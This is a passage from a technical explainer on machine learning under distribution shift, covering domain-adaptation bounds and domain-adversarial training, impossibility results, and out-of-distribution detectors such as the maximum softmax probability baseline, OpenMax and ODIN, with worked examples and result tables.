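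This procedure needs no class labels, but it gives only a lower bound on the divergence. A guarantee would require an upper bound, which Ben-David and colleagues noted is too hard to compute even for linear classifiers. They tested the estimate on Amazon product reviews, training sentiment classifiers on reviews of other products and applying them to clothing reviews. Source products that were easier to distinguish from clothing gave higher target errors, as the theory predicts. For books and DVDs, however, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, so the bound was useful for comparing sources but not for predicting an error rate. They left λ out of the calculation because they expected it to be small, since words of praise usually remain positive across products.

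### Domain-adversarial training

The bound suggests transforming the inputs so that the two domains look alike. If a network computes features with the same distribution in both domains, the divergence between the domains in feature space is zero, and only the source error and λ remain in the bound. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) made this part of ordinary network training in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) extended the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* and called it a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

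The network has a feature extractor, a label predictor that computes the class from the features, and a domain classifier that computes the domain from the same features. Each training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor processes a batch of inputs, half from the source and half from the target.
2. The label predictor classifies the source inputs, which gives a label loss L_y. The target inputs have no labels and do not contribute to this loss.
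3. The domain classifier predicts the domain of every input, which gives a domain loss L_d.
4. The training algorithm updates the label predictor to reduce L_y and the domain classifier to reduce L_d.
5. It updates the feature extractor to reduce L_y and increase L_d, so that the features remain useful for the task but reveal less about the domain.

With θ_f for the parameters of the feature extractor and μ for the step size, the last update is

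$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \kappa\, \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The weight κ controls how much domain matching counts relative to the task. Both papers call it λ, but it is not the λ in the bound.

Standard software adds the gradients from the two losses, which would make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore inserted a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −κ on the way back. For example, with κ = 1, if the label gradient for a parameter is 0.3 and the domain gradient is 0.2, the feature extractor receives a gradient of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The domain classifier still receives the ordinary gradient, so it keeps learning to detect the remaining differences. Ganin and Lempitsky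 raised κ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier gives a noisy signal early in training.

They tested the method on images of digits and traffic signs. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a network trained on labelled target images, which served as an upper limit.

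| Source | Target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial training | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Synthetic digits | SVHN | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic signs | GTSRB | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

Adaptation closed between about 30% and 66% of the gap to the upper limit, but it did not help from MNIST to SVHN. Ganin and Lempitsky pointed out that a network trained on the varied SVHN images already produced similar features for both datasets, while one trained only on MNIST separated them sharply. The method may therefore need the two datasets' features to overlap somewhat before adaptation.

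Domain-adversarial training helped much less on text. Ganin and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, which gave twelve pairs of source and target. Average accuracy was 76.3% with domain-adversarial training and 76.1% for the same network without it. Features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies and can use unlabelled reviews from both domains, raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 80.3%, even though they made the domains easier to distinguish. Adding domain-adversarial training brought it to 81.3%. Ganin and colleagues remarked that the autoencoder result seems to contradict the theory, but the bound is only an upper limit on the target error, and better features can lower the source error or λ by more than they raise the divergence. Making the domains indistinguishable is therefore only one way to adapt,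 and other methods sometimes work better.

### When matched features match the wrong classes

Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues observed that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In domain-adversarial training, λ also depends on the learned features, because they are the label predictor's only input. Training can therefore reduce the source error and the divergence while increasing λ.

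Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave an example where this ruins the result. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and belong to class 1 if they are above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and belong to class 1 if they are below 1.5. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on every input in both domains, so λ is 0.

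Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can distinguish them. But class 1 occupies the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that uses these features is therefore right in exactly one domain at each point, and its source and target error rates add up to 100%. A classifier that makes no errors on the source is wrong on every target input.

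A feature extractor that maps each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have solved the problem, because the features still match perfectly and class 1 occupies the upper half in both domains. The two extractors have the same label loss and domain loss, so the training objective does not favour the correct one. A single labelled target example would be enough to choose between them.

The usual checks, such as reverse validation, can miss this mistake. Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation to choose settings without target labels. They labelled the target inputs with the adapted classifier, trained a second classifier to adapt in the opposite direction, and tested it on held-out source examples. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the first classifier mislabels every target input. If the second classifier uses the same features, it reverses the mistake and classifies every source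 example correctly, so reverse validation measures zero error.

Matching can also fail when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them must predict each class equally often in both. Suppose that half of the source email is spam but only 10% of the target email is. A filter that uses these features and makes no errors on the source marks half of the target email as spam, so it misclassifies at least 40% of the target email. If the filter makes some errors on the source, the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

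Zhao and colleagues proved a general limit that also covers imperfectly matched features. Let Y stand for the class and Z for the features, and let d_JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the class frequencies of the two domains are at least as far apart as the features, then

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

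The limit is loose. For perfectly matched features in the spam example, it gives a combined error of at least 7%, while direct counting gives 40%. In the interval example, where the class frequencies are equal, it gives zero, although the true combined error is 100%. The formula still shows that closer matching raises the minimum combined error when class frequencies differ.

Their experiments with domain-adversarial training fit this account. They adapted networks between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The three datasets have different class frequencies. In the four tasks they plotted, target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The different class frequencies may not have caused the decline, since matching the wrong classes could have the same effect. The decline is a practical problem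 because a developer without target labels cannot tell when target accuracy has peaked.

### Impossibility results

A better algorithm could avoid only some of these failures. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* which assumptions are enough for an algorithm to succeed without target labels. They considered covariate shift, a small divergence between the domains, and a small λ.

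In one of their examples, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all of class 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all of class 1. The classifiers in H divide the line at a single threshold. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both domains and so p(y|x) never conflicts. But a classifier that learns the source perfectly is wrong on nearly all of the target, and λ is close to 1.

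The proof adds a second possible target, with the same inputs but every point in class 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, and any classifier's error rates on the two targets add up to 100%. So for any algorithm and any amount of such data, on at least one of the two targets the error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. Covariate shift and a small divergence are therefore not enough without a small λ. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough without a small divergence. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, even without covariate shift.

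The two domains never overlap, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues pointed out that giving the missing points a very small probability in the source would not change the outcome. The problem for importance weighting would then be rare, very large weights.

They also showed that an analyst cannot determine from unlabelled data whether to reweight. Suppose that source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and belong to class 1, except for those between 0.7 and 0.9, which belong to class 0. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifiers again use a single threshold and predict class 1 below it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which puts every target input in class 0. With weights, only source examples above 0.9 count, and the best threshold puts every target input in class 1. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to 0% if the target inputs belong to class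 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if p(y|x) has changed and they belong to class 0. The divergence is the same in both cases, and λ is small (20% in the first and 10% in the second).

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved that the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under the very strong assumptions that the domains are strongly related and that some classifier in a small, known family makes no errors on the target. They also proved that, in some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target examples, and the number of labelled source examples needed is no larger than in ordinary learning.

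A few target labels can help too. Ganin and Lempitsky added 1,280 labelled photographs to the synthetic images used to train their traffic-sign network. Its error was clearly lower than that of a network trained on either set alone.

The impossibility results still apply in 2026, so new methods need further assumptions to avoid them. For example, the recent density-ratio results of Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assume conditions that exclude the example with odd and even points. A developer without target labels still has to use knowledge of how the two domains arose to judge whether such assumptions hold.

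## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the softmax probability

Reweighting and domain adaptation are meant to keep a model accurate on new data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant only to recognise inputs unlike the training data, so that a person or another system can deal with them. The simplest detector flags an input if the classifier gives its predicted class a low probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this detector on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and researchers still compare new detectors with it.

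### Earlier work on refusing to answer

The idea that a classifier should sometimes refuse to answer is much older than deep learning. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for when to refuse. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of c. If the most likely class has probability p_max, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p_max, so refusing is better whenever p_max is below 1 − c. For example, if referring a patient to a doctor is a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, a diagnostic system should refer every patient whose most likely diagnosis has a probability below 90%.

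Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the refusal rate alone, without checking any diagnoses. Suppose raising the threshold from 90% to 91% makes the system refuse another 2% of patients. It would have misdiagnosed 9% to 10% of them, so the share of all patients who are misdiagnosed falls by about 0.19 percentage points.

Both results assume the system uses the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Chow's rule also covers only the known classes. It identifies inputs that could belong to several of them, but an input that belongs to none has no correct probabilities to compare with the threshold.

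Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that a network can assign very high softmax probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. They used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly made random changes to images and kept any version that raised the network's confidence in some class. Within 200 generations, an MNIST network's median confidence on these images was 99.99%, although they looked nothing like digits. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. When it built images from regular patterns instead, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

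Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the MNIST network with these "fooling images" as an extra class, but the algorithm still found new images that fooled it, even after many rounds. Because the algorithm searched for images that would raise the network's confidence, the experiment shows the worst case and does not establish how confident a network is about unfamiliar inputs that were not chosen to fool it.

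In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) took the fooling images as evidence that a threshold on confidence was not enough for open-set recognition, in which a classifier has to name objects from known classes and reject everything else. Their method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to the softmax and uses the pattern of all the logits instead of only the highest one. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but a fooling image usually raises the hammerhead logit without the related ones.

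OpenMax works as follows:

1. For each class, it averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. It measures how far each of those images lies from the average, and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, it uses the distances to the averages of the ten highest-scoring classes to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier for each of them.
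4. It moves part of each of these classes' logits to the unknown class. The higher the outlier probability, the more it moves.
5. It applies the softmax to the new logits, and rejects the image if "unknown" wins or the winning probability is below a threshold.

The test set contained 50,000 ImageNet images from known classes, 15,000 photographs from other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the same network without rejection. It was less reliable for new classes that resembled known ones. For example, a new kind of shark may produce nearly the usual logits for a shark. This is one reason Bendale and Boult kept the confidence threshold in the last step.

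### The maximum softmax probability as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel went back to the threshold alone. Their detector takes three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Compute the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for a new input and use it as the input's score.
3. Flag the input if its score is below a chosen threshold.

A user can set the threshold from held-out familiar inputs, for example at the score that 95% of them exceed. The detector needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. It is Chow's rule with the network's own probabilities in place of the true ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it both to detect unfamiliar inputs and to detect familiar inputs that the network had misclassified.

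The obvious objection is that these probabilities are often far too high. The softmax depends on the gaps between the highest logit and the others:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne \max} \exp\big(-(z_{\max} - z_k)\big)}$$

Each term in the sum shrinks exponentially as its gap grows, so moderate gaps push the probability close to 1. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the MSP from 0.67 to 0.87, tripling them raises it to 0.95, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.993. An unfamiliar input gets a low probability for every class only if its logits are almost equal, and nothing in ordinary training makes the network produce such logits for unfamiliar inputs.

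A detector can work even when the probabilities are misleading, because it only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. For example, a network might give nearly all familiar images a confidence above 98% and most unfamiliar images about 91%. That 91% is a very poor estimate of the chance that the prediction is right, but a threshold of 95% would still separate most of the unfamiliar images from nearly all the familiar ones.

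### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure for this task. If only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly report three other measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the share of positive examples that score above a threshold against the share of negative examples that do. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose four familiar inputs, the positives here, score 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90, and four unfamiliar inputs score 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70. The familiar input scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%, even though the network's average confidence on the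 unfamiliar inputs is 86%.

AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. If unfamiliar inputs are the positives, recall is the share of them that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common the positives are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Its precision is 94% if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, but only 14% if one in a hundred is. A random detector has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

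FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. In the example with eight inputs, accepting all four familiar inputs would mean also accepting two of the four unfamiliar ones. Some researchers treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar ones, and it is not comparable with the first version.

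### What the experiments found

The MSP was good at separating a network's correct and incorrect predictions on familiar images, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The networks were still far too confident when they were wrong, with an average confidence of 86% on misclassified MNIST digits. The AUROC was 82% for a simple network that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

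The table gives some of Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for unfamiliar inputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Characters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
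| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 47% | 95% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The Gaussian noise result shows that softmax confidence can be badly wrong as a probability and still help separate real digits from noise. The network classified random noise as digits with 91% average confidence, but it gave real digits higher confidence often enough to reach an AUROC of 90%.

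Detection was weakest when the new data most resembled the training data. For the part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire, the AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel described as closer in style to newswire and "atypically close to the training distribution". The AUROC was 75% for the five held-out newsgroups, which contained the same kind of text on different subjects.

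How similar inputs look or sound to a person does not fully explain the results. Gaussian noise looks less like a digit than a handwritten character does, yet it was harder to detect. Two speech experiments suggest that the MSP seems to detect inputs that confuse the network, rather than all inputs that are new to it. Hendrycks and Gimpel added recordings of places such as airports and restaurants to English speech. One recogniser made more than twice as many errors on the noisy speech, and the MSP detected the noise with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. The error rate of a different network, which classified short stretches of sound, rose only from 29.69% to an average of 30.43%. For that network, the AUROC fell to 70% for car noise and 68% for restaurant noise.

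Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector that used more than the softmax. They trained a classifier together with a decoder that reconstructed the input from the classifier's internal features. They then froze both and trained extra layers, the "abnormality module", to tell clean training examples from distorted copies. These layers used the reconstruction error, among other information. This raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% on the second speech network and from 93% to 100% on MNIST.

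These gains depend partly on the choice of distorted copies. The speech module was trained on artificial noise and tested on recorded noise, which is different but related. On Chinese speech, which is less like the training distortions, the improvement was smaller, from 79% to 90%. The MNIST module's perfect score on Gaussian noise is not evidence that it can detect new kinds of input, because its training distortions included Gaussian noise. Its perfect score on printed characters, up from 87%, is better evidence of that ability.

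### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common kind of network necessarily gives high-confidence predictions on some unfamiliar inputs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Each unit stays either on or off throughout a region, so the logits there are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

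The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line must stay in one of them for good. From there on, each logit has the form

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope v_k · x, the gap between the highest logit and every other logit grows in proportion to α, and the MSP approaches 1. For example, with two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and no constants, the confidence is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region has two classes with identical v_k, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

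No threshold below 100% can catch all of these inputs. Dividing the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling and the ODIN detector do, only slows the rise in confidence. In radial basis function networks, by contrast, the logits depend on the distance to training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that these logits all approach zero far from the data, so each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

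The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how much they can be multiplied. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect matters in practice by multiplying images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After they moved every pixel back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% on each of the four datasets.

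They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers from SVHN, this raised the AUROC of the MSP from 85.0% to 98.1% and lowered FPR95 from 78.3% to 11.8%. Before this training, the detector accepted more than three quarters of the unfamiliar images despite its AUROC of 85%. Lowering confidence far from the training data hardly changed the result when the unfamiliar images were close to it. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.2% and FPR95 from 71.5% to 71.1%.

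### How the baseline compares with newer detectors

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about forty detection methods under the same conditions and found that none was best on every dataset. It divided unfamiliar images into "near" and "far" groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes.

The table gives AUROC for five detectors that need no special training. MaxLogit uses the highest logit as the score, KNN uses the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's feature space, and ASH removes or rescales some of the network's activations before computing a score.

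| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| OpenMax | 87.6% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| MaxLogit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On ImageNet, the newer methods improved far more on far images than on near ones. ASH beat the MSP by 10.5 percentage points on far images but by only 2.2 on near images. On CIFAR-10, ASH did much worse than the MSP. OpenMax did slightly worse than the MSP on near images from both datasets. *BootOOD* (2025) also notes that detectors applied to an already trained network often stop improving when the new images are similar in meaning to the known classes.

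Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect, so near images are harder there partly by definition. The CIFAR groups are based on the content of the images, and for a CIFAR-100 network the MSP did slightly better on near images (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%). Detection therefore often gets worse as unfamiliar images become more similar to the training data, but not always.

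MaxLogit often beats the MSP on large datasets, and the formula for the MSP suggests why:

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{k} \exp(z_k)$$

The subtraction removes information about the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same MSP as logits of 12, 11 and 10. If unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller logits, MaxLogit can use this difference, unlike the MSP. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the other high logits also carry useful information. On ImageNet, combining them with the highest logit reduced FPR95 by 6.73% compared with MaxLogit.

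The way a network was trained can matter as much as the detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture but different training methods. The MSP was among the lower-ranked detectors on average. But no detector was best for every network, and several of the leading ones had their best or nearly best results on the standard network that researchers usually test on. The match between detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the detector or the network alone.

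Krumpl and colleagues also found that the MSP was much worse at separating unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones (AUROC 67.70%) than from correctly classified familiar ones (90.72%). GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of activations throughout the network, scored about 89.7% in both cases. However, the MSP was better at finding mistakes on familiar images, with an AUROC of 84.75%, while GRAM did no better than chance (50.03%).

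When the MSP flags a familiar image that the network has misclassified, that is a success for a user who wants to avoid wrong answers but a false alarm for one who wants to know whether the data have changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard families of detectors, not only the MSP, measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution.

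The MSP baseline still outperforms newer detectors in some settings. *MARVEL* (2026) tested detectors on three collections of medical images in which some classes had few examples. The MSP had the highest AUROC on all three, between 85.2% and 91.7%, while KNN reached 69.8% to 72.3%. All the detectors used networks trained with MARVEL's own method, so the ranking may not hold for networks trained in the standard way.

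*CORE* (2026) reports that scores computed only from logits, such as the MSP and MaxLogit, were the most consistent kind of detector across network architectures. However, if an unfamiliar image resembles a known class closely enough to produce the logits of a confident prediction, no score based on those logits can distinguish it from a familiar image. A detector would have to find the difference in the network's internal features or in the image itself.

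## ODIN, density models and the problem of testing detectors

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", adds two steps to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) reported that ODIN missed far fewer unfamiliar images than the MSP and, like the MSP, did not require retraining the classifier. Other researchers at the time modelled the density of the training inputs or trained classifiers on artificial outliers. Later work found weaknesses in all three approaches and in the tests used to compare detectors.

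### How ODIN computes its score

ODIN divides every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

$$S_k(x; T) = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. Guo and colleagues used a temperature to correct a network's confidence. ODIN instead uses temperatures as high as 1,000, which make the class probabilities almost equal. The top score is then useless as a measure of confidence, but ODIN can still use it to rank images.

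ODIN also changes the image slightly to raise its top score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the score, and every value moves by the same small amount ε. Liang and colleagues adapted this step from adversarial examples, which use similar changes to lower the score of the correct class.

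The whole procedure is:

1. Pass the image through the network and compute the top softmax score at temperature T.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that score with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score.
4. Pass the changed image through the network and compute its top score at the same temperature.
5. Flag the image if the new score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, use the network's ordinary prediction for the original image.

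Liang and colleagues explained the effect of the temperature with an approximation that holds when T is large. Let U₁ be the average gap between the highest logit and each of the others, and U₂ the average squared gap. With K classes,

$$S_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

A large U₁ raises the score and a large U₂ lowers it. In the ODIN paper's measurements, familiar images usually had a larger U₁. But among images with the same U₁, familiar ones tended to have a larger U₂, because some of the known classes resemble each other and others do not. A high temperature makes the U₂ term negligible and leaves only the U₁ term, which helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

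For example, suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unfamiliar image has logits of 5, 2 and 2. The ordinary softmax wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image higher, with a top probability of 91% against 88% for the dog. The largest logit exceeds the other two by an average of 6 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar image. At a temperature of 1,000, the scores are 0.3347 for the dog and 0.3340 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog now ranks higher. In experiments, raising the temperature above about 100 brought little further improvement.

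The change to the image helps for a different reason. For small ε,

$$\log S_{\max}(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log S_{\max}(x; T) + \varepsilon\, \big\lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\max}(x; T) \big\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. When ε is 0.001, two images that both score 0.80 but have sums of 100 and 40 rise to scores of about 0.88 and 0.83. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar images with the same score, so the change moves the two groups' scores apart. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

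Both explanations rely on patterns that Liang and colleagues measured in their own test images, and other unfamiliar images may not have smaller gaps or gradients.

### Results on easy and hard pairs

The table gives FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed. All results are for a DenseNet, a standard image network of the time. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, and iSUN contains photographs of scenes.

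| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 84.8% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

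Liang and colleagues report the fall from 34.7% to 4.3% in their abstract. The size of the improvement depends partly on the network, since a Wide ResNet on the same pair of datasets only improved from 38.9% to 23.4%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN still accepted about half of the iSUN scenes.

For the test in the last row, Liang and colleagues trained the network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used images from the other 20 as the unfamiliar ones, so both groups had the same source and style. ODIN missed 81.1% of the images from the new classes, hardly fewer than the MSP. In one case, the network's logits for a red pepper, from a class it had never seen, were much like its logits for an apple. Both of ODIN's steps work through the logits, so they can do little to separate images whose logits are so similar.

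Liang and colleagues also measured how far apart the image collections were, using the kind of distance that kernel mean matching minimises. The distance from the familiar images was 0.41 for cropped TinyImageNet, 0.11 for iSUN and 0.057 for the 20 held-out classes. Detection tended to get worse as the distance shrank.

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images that a real user would lack. For each unfamiliar collection, they set aside 1,000 of its images and chose the temperature and ε that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. This could have inflated ODIN's results, so they also tuned on one collection and tested on another. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet was 7.5% with six of the seven tuning sets, including random noise, and 14.9% with the seventh. The MSP's FPR95 was 40.7%, so most of ODIN's improvement did not depend on tuning with images from the test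 collection.

That check covered only datasets that differ clearly from CIFAR-10. For the 20 held-out classes, a harder case, the best settings were a temperature of 1 and an ε of 0.0002. These settings are almost the same as the MSP baseline, which is ODIN with a temperature of 1 and an ε of 0.

### How many alarms are real

Liang and colleagues also reported a "detection error", which assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common. In most uses, unfamiliar inputs are much rarer, which lowers a detector's precision.

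Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that ODIN matches its best-known result, an FPR95 of 4.3%. It would detect about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, but it would also flag 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495 inputs. Only about 16% of the inputs it flagged would be unfamiliar.

A better detector would hardly change this figure at the same threshold. If it caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, it would also raise 495 false alarms, so 17% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of familiar inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs it would catch at that threshold. With the FPR95 of 81.1% from the CIFAR-100 split, ODIN would catch 19 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, and about 4% of its alarms would be real.

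Ma, Zou and Liu argue in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers have focused on scores and neglected the rule that turns a score into a decision. They treat a stream of inputs as a series of statistical tests, and their algorithm keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, below a level the user chooses in advance. This is the quantity that matters in the example. The algorithm cannot make a weak score more informative, so a detector that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs poorly can meet a strict limit only by missing most of the unfamiliar ones.

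### Density models

A more direct way to find unusual inputs is to model p(x), the density of the training inputs, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. A user trains a density model alongside the classifier and rejects any input whose density is below a threshold, because the classifier has probably seen too few nearby examples to be reliable.

The density of images is hard to estimate, which is also a problem for importance weighting. Deep generative models, which learn to produce images like those in the training set, seemed to offer a solution because several kinds also assign a likelihood to any image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that likelihood is lower for unfamiliar images.

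Most of their experiments used Glow, a flow model. A flow converts an image x into a code f(x) of the same size through reversible steps, and computes the density exactly:

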